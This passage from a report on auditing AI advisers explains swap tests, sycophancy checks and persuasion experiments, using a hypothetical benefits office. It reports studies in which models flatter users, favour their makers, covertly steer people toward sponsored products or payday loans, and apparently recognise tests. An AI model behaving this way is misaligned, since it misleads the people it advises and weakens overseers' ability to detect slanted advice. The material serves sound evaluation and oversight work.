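An office could use all these measures and still miss capture. Two systems might each err in 50 of 1,000 files, with one wrongly refusing 25 claims and wrongly granting 25, and the other wrongly refusing 50. An officer who overrides 60 times and corrects 20 errors could have the same follow rate, the same balance of overrides and the same losses with both. Weighting wrongful refusals more heavily would make the second system look worse, but an even-handed system that made more mistakes could look just as bad. To find a slant, someone has to test whether the advice itself leans toward one outcome.

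The problem is worse if the office treats its past decisions as the correct answers. Suppose earlier assessors refused too many people with chronic pain, and the system learned to do the same. The system's refusals then count as accurate, and an official who resists them appears to rely on it too little.

Several of the measures can miss a loss of ability because they take the person's current ability as given. Suppose that in Lind's first year with a system, her first answer is right in 30 of the files where the advice is wrong, and she keeps it in 15. Five years later, her first answer is right in only ten such files, and she keeps it in five. Her correct-stay rate is 50% in both years, though she now stops a third as many errors. Guo and colleagues' benchmark has the same limitation, because a rational decision-maker choosing between her first answers and the AI's would follow the AI more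 often as hers got worse. If she eventually has nothing useful to add, complete deference counts as appropriate under the benchmark.

A randomised trial can mislead in a similar way. If assessors are right 95% of the time with the advice and 85% without it, the system adds 10 points. If their unaided accuracy later falls to 75%, it adds 20, and a manager may conclude that the system has become twice as valuable. The office can avoid this mistake by keeping the trial running and comparing the unaided group's accuracy from year to year on cases of similar difficulty.

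## Testing the advice for a systematic slant

An adviser that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm if its mistakes all go the same way. Suppose that 1,000 people who qualify for a benefit apply to each of two offices. In the first, the AI system wrongly refuses 10% of them at random, so a second run of the same file might well come out differently. In the second, it wrongly refuses only 4%, but all 40 have chronic pain, because the system gives too little weight to symptoms that no scan can show. If everyone who was refused appeals and the offices simply run the files again, about 10 of the 100 refusals will stand in the first office and all 40 will stand in the second.

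The 4% system also concentrates the harm. If 80 of the 1,000 applicants have chronic pain, half of them lose the benefit, while nobody in the other office faces a risk above 10%. The 4% system would still be better for someone who did not know which condition she would one day claim for, if nobody could appeal. But a manager who knows only the two error rates cannot tell who bears the errors, who gains from them or whether an appeal would correct them.

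### How a swap test works

A swap test puts the same question to a system twice, with one irrelevant detail changed, to see whether the advice changes too. Suppose an investigator suspects that Lind's system refuses claims more readily when her agency has to pay for them. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a detail that should not matter. The law on who qualifies is the same whoever pays, so the investigator chooses the source of the money.
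2. Write matched versions of each file. In one version the agency will pay, in the other the national treasury will, and every other word is the same. A third version with no mention of payment helps to show which of the two has shifted.
3. Put each version to the system many times, always in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
4. Compare the difference between the versions with the variation within each version.

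The last step is necessary because language models often give different answers to the same question. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts, three times each, and had another model label the replies for three kinds of flattery. All three labels matched in only 75.8% of cases. A tester who tried each version once could easily mistake this variation for a slant.

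Suppose the investigator runs each version of one file 100 times, and the system recommends refusal 62 times when the agency pays and 45 times when the treasury pays. If the source of the money made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 2% of the time. With only 20 runs of each version, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

Even 200 runs of one file are evidence only about that file. To make a claim about the system, the investigator should calculate the gap for each of, say, 60 files and see how much the gaps vary. If they average six points with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/√60, or about 2.6 points, so the average gap is 2.3 times its standard error. Once each file has had a reasonable number of runs, adding files helps more than adding runs.

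An average can also hide slants that cancel out. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as those about loans and promotions, from a dataset used by Tamkin and colleagues. They varied the race and gender of the person concerned and compared each answer with the model's answer to a version that mentioned neither. GPT-4.1's answers shifted by an average of 3.85 units, regardless of direction, on a log-odds scale where each unit multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by about 2.7. The investigator should therefore report the average size of the shifts as well as their average direction.

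Telling a model to ignore a detail, such as a person's race or gender, does not work as well as removing it. When Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 that instruction, favouritism between groups fell somewhat, but its answers moved further from those it gave without the information, by 4.64 units on average. When they asked it to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender, the figure rose to 9.24.

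### Prompts that officials might write

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* applies this kind of test to government work. The organisation, which is based in Germany and Switzerland and campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, had little access to officials' real prompts, so it wrote some based on official guidance.

In one test, a policy analyst asked a chatbot to answer two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices wanted to be evidence-based and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution about regulation, with medium confidence in both answers.

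AlgorithmWatch attributes this to the change in which politician the analyst was addressing, but the emails also stated different opinions. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's wrote that it worried about the burden on companies. The chatbot may have responded to the party, the stated opinion or both. Putting Merz's name on Esken's email would separate the two. Either way, an official who saw only one reply would not know from it that the other office had received the opposite assessment.

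The second test is cleaner because only the named source changed. A chatbot rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the argument was attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research institute, and 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation. It explained that the foundation had always opposed nuclear power, so the attribution was implausible. A human reader might instead give the argument extra credit for being strong enough to convert an opponent.

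These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch stresses that the effect was not universal. Sometimes a similar change made no difference, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that the user wanted support for a particular view. Michele Loi, who worked on the tests, describes 26 runs of the source swaps with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in a separate paper, *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The ratings did not change in eight of those runs. The model usually rated the same argument under seven attributions within one conversation, so an earlier rating could have affected a later one.

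Loi then ran a larger study, requesting each rating separately and obtaining 2,976 usable ratings. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.742 for CODEPINK and 0.721 for College Republicans. CODEPINK's rating was lower only for the national-security argument, which a simple dislike of the group would not explain. Loi's best-supported explanation is that the model marked down an argument that did not fit its supposed source. GPT-4o showed no such effect above 0.05, Loi's reference point.

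A test with only one argument can therefore misidentify a slant. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models. In the preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), all four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6% overall and 24% on politics and international relations. This could reflect prejudice against Chinese people, or a mismatch between the statement and the views a Chinese person would be expected to hold. Loi points to a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence, where agreement fell from 85% to zero. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the Chinese government's position.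 To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to include statements that the Chinese government supports.

### Loyalty to the maker

Testers can also swap one company's name for another's, but real companies have different scandals, so a model could have good reason to judge one more harshly than another. Finke and Casper therefore had each of their 21 models discuss the bad news about all seven companies. They gathered two years of stories from the New York Times and the link-sharing site Hacker News, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to select the most damaging ones and remove duplicates. They then added suggestions from experts and more stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, for which the search had found only 12, bringing the total to 206.

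Finke and Casper tested three models from each company, usually including its oldest and newest available. The 25 prompt templates included requests for a summary and questions about whether the journalist was fair and whether to boycott the company or replace its leadership. A judging model then scored each response from 1 to 5 on tone, substance and whether it left out damaging information. They averaged the three scores, with higher numbers meaning kinder treatment.

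Suppose that one company's models average 3.0 on stories about their maker and 2.5 on other stories. The difference might arise because the maker's scandals are milder. If other companies' models average 2.8 and 2.5 on the same two sets, the stories themselves account for 0.3 of the 0.5-point difference. The remaining 0.2 is partiality. Dividing by the scale's range of four points gives 0.05. Finke and Casper estimate this for all companies at once with the equation

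score = overall average + model + story + judge + template + θ × own + error,

where "own" is ½ if the story is about the model's maker and −½ if it is not. The other terms allow for models that are kind to everyone, stories that are worse than others, harsh judges and leading questions. The partiality, θ, would be 1 if a model wholly excused its maker and wholly condemned every other company. To check for chance, Finke and Casper shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times and re-estimated θ each time.

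| Company | Partiality in Finke and Casper (95% interval) | Own-company tests in *Value Leakage* |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | not tested |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | leaned towards Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | mostly neutral |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | not tested |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | not tested |
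| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | leaned slightly against Google |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last three are compatible with no partiality. xAI's figure amounts to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Models from the same company also differed, with DeepSeek V3.2 scoring 0.133 and the newer V4 Pro 0.048.

The judging models could have distorted the scores, since they came from the same seven companies. Finke and Casper did not tell the judges which model had written a response. They also tested whether judges gave higher scores when the story was about their own maker, and found no such effect, with estimates between −0.005 and 0.016. The equation accounts for a judge that is lenient to everybody. But these checks can't show whether all the judges are wrong in the same way about what a candid answer looks like.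 To check that, an office would need people to score a sample of responses without knowing which model wrote them, as two annotators did for Klem and Peters.

The own-company tests in *Value Leakage* involve more ordinary requests. In one, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability five to eight percentage points lower, depending on the wording, when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT-5.5's answers moved by at most one point, with no consistent direction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in the test with the social media post, where the user asked about any company reaching artificial general intelligence and the tagged company was incidental. That result is stronger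 evidence of a slant than the investment result, because a question about investing in Anthropic is partly a question about Anthropic, and some models did read it that way.

The result of that test depended heavily on the question's wording. Gemini's average shift of 3.9 points against Google came from three versions of the question, which produced shifts of 9.7 and 2.5 points against Google and 0.4 points in its favour. A tester who used only one version could have reported a large slant or none, depending on the version.

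Another test shows how fact-checking can miss a slant. A user with an interesting job is offered duller but better-paid work at another company, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user worked at Anthropic and might leave. The paper exists, and a reader who looked it up would find nothing wrong. The slant is in how often the model mentioned it, which a reader can't see from a single response.

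Readers should treat differences between companies in these tests with some caution. The researchers developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude, so they were more likely to keep tasks on which Claude showed a slant. GPT models also favoured their maker in one setting, when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, graded general-knowledge and writing answers that were labelled with the names of different models but had all been written by the same one. When Codex graded mathematical proofs, it rated the leading OpenAI and Anthropic labels equally. Together with Finke and Casper's small positive result for OpenAI, this suggests that a model can favour its maker in one task and be neutral in another, so an office should test the task it uses the system for.

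### Slant towards the user

Tests for loyalty to the maker can miss sycophancy entirely. In one of Finke and Casper's templates, the user suspects that the story is false, and in another, the user suspects that it is correct. If models agree with the user both times, the equation treats the difference in their answers as an effect of the template and removes it. This correction is right for measuring loyalty, but it also removes the evidence of sycophancy.

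Sycophancy is a slant even though it doesn't consistently favour any one party. Suppose half of Lind's colleagues are strict and half are lenient, and they tell the system their first impression of each file. If the system agrees with all of them, its advice will show no overall lean towards refusal. The follow rate will also be very high, because the advice repeats the assessors' own first impressions.

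The test should therefore change which side the user is on. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, over things like an overhanging tree or a roommate's dirty dishes, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. GPT-4.1's support for a party rose by an average of 9.34 log-odds units when that party was the user, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. In a minority of disputes, though, it leaned against the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user on average, so a system that passes a sycophancy test after such an instruction may now be slanted against the user.

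Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure how far a model's agreement shifts when the user's wording favors one answer and then the opposite one. Across six models, the shift grew as the wording became more committed. They too found that an instruction to avoid sycophancy can backfire. When they asked the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, the shift fell close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence.

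That last check matters because people often have good reasons for their opinions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that researchers attribute too much of this behaviour to a wish for approval, since models also adopt claims that the prompt credits to someone other than the user. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. A tester can allow for this by adding a version in which one of Lind's colleagues holds the opinion. If the advice shifts just as far, the system is too easily swayed by any assertion. Only the additional shift when Lind holds the opinion is a slant towards her. The opinion should also contain no facts about the claimant, because new facts ought to change the advice.

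### Testing the system that people use

Most researchers test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, while most people use a website or an app, where the company may add instructions that the tester never sees. Klem and Peters compared app and API replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, counting those that flattered or excused the user. ChatGPT's rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the API. Claude and Gemini also had higher rates in the app, but DeepSeek's was lower there, at 60.5% against 68.3%.

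DeepSeek's API and app differed most in a test that presented each conflict from both sides. Klem and Peters asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, and counted a pair as sycophantic if the model cleared both narrators. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in the app. Because the model had to answer yes or no, it would also count as sycophantic if it judged that neither person had done wrong, regardless of who was narrating. This affects both rates, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap between them, since the pairs were the same.

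A single sentence in a model's hidden instructions can produce a slant. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names GPT and Gemini. On the public website, 98.4% of its matches favoured GPT, but through the API the figure was 52.7%, close to chance. The researchers suspected that the API version lacked information about which model it was. When they added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 94.3%. An office that tests its supplier's model without the hidden instructions used in the staff version might therefore miss a large slant.

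Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. At least 23 of the responses Finke and Casper collected from Claude models included a remark that the user might be testing the model, for instance by checking whether it would accept a fabricated document. At each of the four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least partial. The companies may have reduced the slant, or newer models may be better at recognising tests. Old files from the office's own records, with names changed and one detail swapped, are less likely to look like a test than prompts written for the purpose.

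### Which answer is neutral

A swap test does not require anyone to know the right answer, but it does require agreement that the swapped detail is irrelevant, and people may reasonably disagree about that. Loi argues that ignoring the source of an argument is a policy choice, not a neutral default. When a reader cannot check a claim, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose. But the models Loi tested had no consistent rule for treating sources. Claude Sonnet 4 marked down an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt when it was attributed to Esken, because her party usually favours more spending. In another run, it rated an argument for loosening the limit higher when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his change of mind made the case more convincing. An office should therefore write down in advance whether, and how, a source may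 affect the advice.

The law settles much of this for Lind's system. But a swap test would miss a system that treats every version of a file equally badly. If the system undervalues chronic pain, it will refuse the same claimants whether the agency or the treasury pays. Finding that kind of slant requires comparing the system's decisions with correct answers, such as those from the panel of experienced assessors.

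The investigator then has to decide how an unslanted system's errors would divide, which depends on how many claimants qualify. Of the leaning system's 40 errors, 36 were wrongful refusals. If wrongful refusals and wrongful grants were equally likely, 36 or more refusals would occur less than once in a million times. But if 300 of the 400 claimants qualify, a system that made errors at random would have three times as many chances to refuse wrongly as to grant wrongly. About 30 of its 40 errors would then be refusals, and it would make 36 or more about 1.6% of the time. That result is still evidence of a slant, but it is far weaker than if the two errors were equally likely.

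None of these results would prove that anyone intended the slant. Finke and Casper note that under Anthropic's published guidance, Claude should be cautious about actions that could harm the company, but should not privilege the company's interests when helping users. The first instruction could produce a pro-Anthropic slant without anyone intending it. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, only 0.2% of its word matches favoured GPT. Its preference followed whatever name it had been given, which looks more like a general habit of self-praise than a rule to protect OpenAI. Word matching is very different from advising on a disability claim, however. An investigator who wants to prove intent will need the kind of evidence that exposed Practice Fusion, such as payments, design documents and admissions.

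## Testing whether slanted advice changes decisions

The Practice Fusion case did not establish how many of the prescriptions depended on the sponsored alerts. An investigator who finds a slant in AI advice likewise still has to find out whether it changed decisions. The slant contributes to capture only if it did, and the people who received the advice may have ignored it, corrected it or already leaned the same way.

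The most direct test is to choose at random which option the adviser favours, then count how often people choose that option. If 30% of a shop's customers buy the sponsored kettle, they may be responding to the promotion, or they may just prefer that kettle. But if the shop picks the sponsored kettle at random from five, it will on average be no better than the others, and customers who ignore the promotion will choose it about 20% of the time. The promotion accounts for anything reliably above that.

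Lind's office could run this test on closed files, where it cannot harm a claimant. Suppose the investigator takes 200 files that experienced assessors found hard to decide, and randomly assigns half a recommendation to refuse and half a recommendation to grant. If assessors refuse 65% of the first group and 35% of the second, changing the recommendation changes the decision in about 30% of such files. If a slant then made the system wrongly recommend refusal in 20 more files each quarter, the office would wrongly refuse about six more claims, provided that those files are about as hard as the ones in the test.

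### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran this kind of test with 2,012 American ebook readers. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways:

- search placement: an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without a label;
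- chat placement: a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally;
- persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to talk participants into choosing a sponsored book;
- labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same aim, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book;
- concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade without letting participants notice.

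| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

Since chance would give 20%, persuasion led roughly 41 in every 100 participants to choose a book they otherwise would not have. The gap between search placement and chat placement could easily be due to chance, so the chat window itself made little difference. Salvi and colleagues used five models from different companies and found no significant differences between them.

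The label and warning may have helped a little, but more than half of the participants who received them still chose a sponsored book (55.5%, compared with 61.2% without them). The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The two conditions also belonged to separate studies, run about two weeks apart.

The chatbots mostly promoted sponsored books without lying. Plainly false praise was only about three percentage points more common in their descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. But they wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book, and they often attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the others in these ways. This is only a correlation, since each chatbot adapted its tactics to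 the conversation, but it suggests that an investigator should read what an adviser writes about the options it is not promoting.

These results do not apply to every chatbot that carries advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the adverts clearly and keep them separate from the answers. If it does, the arrangement is closer to chat placement than to persuasion.

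After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. With open persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). The average was low mainly because most participants noticed no steering, since those who did could usually tell which books were favoured.

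The score also depends on what people call bias. Participants in the labelled condition scored only 35.1%, even though the labels were visible throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments.

### Whether the buyers lost anything

Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, 3.2 points with chat placement and 1.2 points with search placement. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. A defender of sponsored advice might add that if people are content with what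 they were persuaded to choose, the advice has distorted their choices without harming them.

That may be true of these books, which came from readers' lists of the best of the 2010s and 2020s. Choosing the sponsored books at random makes influence easy to detect, but it also means they were on average as good as the rest, which removes one of the main reasons to expect a loss. A real company may pay to promote something that would not sell on its merits.

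The dollar offer is also a coarse measure. Someone who would have valued her own choice at $6 and values the chatbot's choice at $2 will keep the book either way, so the offer won't detect her $4 loss. Most participants gave up a book for a dollar although the average price was $7.40, so they had little to lose. A fall of five points is small as a share of all participants, but it is about one in seven of those who had kept their book. Those people learned that their book was sponsored, but not which one they would have chosen without the chatbot.

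To measure loss, a tester needs a standard that the advice cannot influence, such as a record of what people wanted before the conversation. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows why a transcript is not enough. Suppose one pair of headphones is excellent for comfort, another is excellent on some other feature, and both have the same battery life. An assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort says so and gets the comfortable pair, which is worth 0.80 to her on Li's scale, against 0.53 for the other. A second shopper cares most about the feature the assistant left out, but he prefers comfort to battery life, so he gives the same answer and gets the same pair. It is worth 0.53 to him, against 0.76 for the other. The two conversations are identical, so a reader could not tell which shopper would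 have been better off with the other pair.

Li tested slanted questions on 40 cases with simulated shoppers whose preferences he had fixed in advance. When the assistant was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70% and the average value to the shopper fell by 0.055. All of the loss came from the 24 cases where the sponsored product was not the best one. A judging model checked 20 of the recommendations and rated all of them consistent with the shopper's answers. A milder instruction that only mentioned the benefit to the platform changed no choices. Real shoppers may behave differently, for example by volunteering information the assistant did not ask for.

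*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows theoretically that an assistant that honestly ranks the best option first can still cause a harmful switch through the alternative it displays beside that option.

Another approach is to give people options of known quality. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist. In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden aim. They did so in 28.3% of cases with a neutral agent, or 35.8% according to the paper's abstract. The neutral group is needed because some people switch to a harmful option even when the agent has no hidden aim. Giving the agent with a hidden aim a list of psychological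 tactics made no further difference to how often people switched.

Price can also serve as the standard for judging whether advice is slanted. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two similar flights. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

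The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700, so a traveller who always followed a model that recommended the sponsored flight half the time would overpay by about $375 a trip on average. Wu and colleagues tested only the models, not whether people follow their advice. To learn how much people actually lose, an investigator would have to combine this kind of result with an experiment like Salvi's.

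In Lind's office, where the law is the standard, a wrongful refusal hurts the person refused rather than Lind, who takes the advice. We therefore can't judge whether a refusal did harm by whether Lind is content with it.

### Hiring, politics, writing and quarrels

The experiment closest to Lind's situation concerns hiring, where the adviser's slant also affects a third party. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system and varied the system's racial bias. The study had more than 500 participants and covered 16 occupations, according to the researchers' account in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral system. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when the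 bias was severe, they chose the candidates the system favored roughly 90% of the time. Having a person approve every decision is therefore not enough to stop a slant, even when that person has no bias of their own.

Experiments on political opinion are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that newer models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did.

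People can also encounter slanted advice without asking for it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,004 participants. An AI summary on a search results page moved readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies towards the summary's stance.

But people who change their opinions do not always change their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged British adults to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was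 0.05. With only 15 versions, a true correlation of 0.5 remains possible, but the second experiment gave a similar result. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An office should therefore count its staff's decisions rather than rely on a survey of their beliefs.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the frequency of manipulative phrases in the advice did not reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An investigator therefore cannot judge the effect of advice by counting such phrases. The control group read information cards that were slanted in the same way, which helps to separate the effect of the conversation from that of the one-sided facts.

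Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for an opinion. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about social issues while a biased assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased. The researchers deliberately made the assistant opinionated. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which used a similar assistant, calls this an "analytic extreme", meant to make the process easier to observe. An ordinary autocomplete tool would probably have a smaller effect on any one letter, but an official who uses it to draft refusal letters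 all day would see many suggestions.

Flattering advice affects how people think about their own quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. This comparison had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that people followed through.

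### Warnings, tables and neutral questions

Warnings have had little effect in these experiments. Labels only weakly influenced book buyers, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues were surprised to find that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

Changing the request works better, at least in tests on models. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models, adding a sentence to the user's message to request a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models.

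The table may have contributed little to the reduction. When Maier and colleagues asked for the cheapest acceptable flight but not for a table, the rate in the open-weight models had already fallen to 2.4%. They did not test a table without the instruction to choose on price. A traveller can give that instruction, but Lind has no equivalent, because no single column in a table would settle whether somebody is too ill to work. She could still ask the system to set out the evidence for and against each criterion before making a recommendation, and the office could test whether that makes her decisions less dependent on the recommendation.

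A table also cannot help someone who does not know to ask for one. In a separate test with a user in financial distress and payday lenders as sponsors, the open-weight models promoted a lender or a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues see safety training as the only remedy in such cases.

If the slant is in the questions, a neutral question can undo it. In Li's simulation, asking a neutral follow-up question in doubtful cases reduced the average loss to 0.0008, the same as asking the neutral question from the start. This approach suits an office that designs its own intake forms, because it can set the questions itself and use the system only for the recommendation.

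Anyone testing a defence should measure noticing and choosing separately, because the label on the books nearly doubled the detection score but barely changed what people chose. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which ten of the assistant's 28 messages are manipulative. Participants can flag any message they find suspicious, and the researchers separately count how often participants choose the option the assistant favours. Because the other messages are ordinary, the researchers can also check whether a defence just makes people suspicious of everything. Before revealing the assistant's aim, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) asks participants what they think the assistant was trying to achieve, which avoids prompting them with the word "bias".

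### How little satisfaction proves

Users can be happy with a slanted adviser and notice nothing wrong, so a supplier accused of slanted advice offers only weak evidence against the charge when it cites their satisfaction. In the financial dilemmas, 86.8% of people who had talked to the agent with a hidden aim found it helpful, against 97.5% for the neutral agent. If an investigator initially thinks the two kinds of adviser are equally likely, one user's report that the adviser was helpful lowers the probability of a hidden aim only from 50% to 47%, since 86.8 / (86.8 + 97.5) is 0.47.

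A user's failure to notice bias is about equally weak evidence. When the chatbot was persuading book buyers, 77.7% of them reported no bias. With chat placement, the published scores imply that about 90% reported none. Starting again from even odds, one buyer's report of no bias lowers the probability of active persuasion to 46%, or to about 49% if the chatbot had instructions to conceal the persuasion.

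Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the flattering advice 9% higher in quality than the critical advice and trusted the chatbot more when it flattered them. An office that chose its AI adviser by user ratings might therefore choose the more slanted one.

Reports from many users are more informative, but only if there is something to compare them with. If users are randomly assigned to one of two advisers, and 22% of one group complain of steering compared with 10% of the other, the difference is worth investigating. An office with a single adviser and a 10% complaint rate can't tell whether that many users would complain about even an unslanted adviser, or whether the advice is slanted and most users haven't noticed.

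## Testing whether people notice wrong advice

People who notice no slant in their adviser might still catch a recommendation that is plainly wrong. A tester can check this by planting known wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people reject. The AI stays on, so the test measures judgment under normal working conditions.

### Planting errors in real work

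In Lind's office, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Choose errors that a competent person could catch. The system might recommend refusing a claimant as fit for work although a consultant's letter in the file says she cannot stand for ten minutes. Two experienced assessors who have not seen the recommendation should agree on the right answer. Some planted errors should be wrongful grants, in case assessors catch mistakes in only one direction.
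2. Mix the errors into real work at a low, known rate, such as one file in 50, and choose the files at random.
3. Stop the errors before they cause harm. The software holds the decision on each planted file until someone outside the team has checked it, and it does so without delaying the claimant's letter.
4. Record both the planted errors that assessors catch and the good recommendations that they wrongly reject.

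The last step is necessary because anyone can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Suppose two assessors each decide 1,000 files, with 20 planted errors and 980 good recommendations. One catches 10 errors and wrongly rejects 10 good recommendations. The other catches 14 errors but wrongly rejects 294 good recommendations. The second assessor has a higher catch rate but is much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

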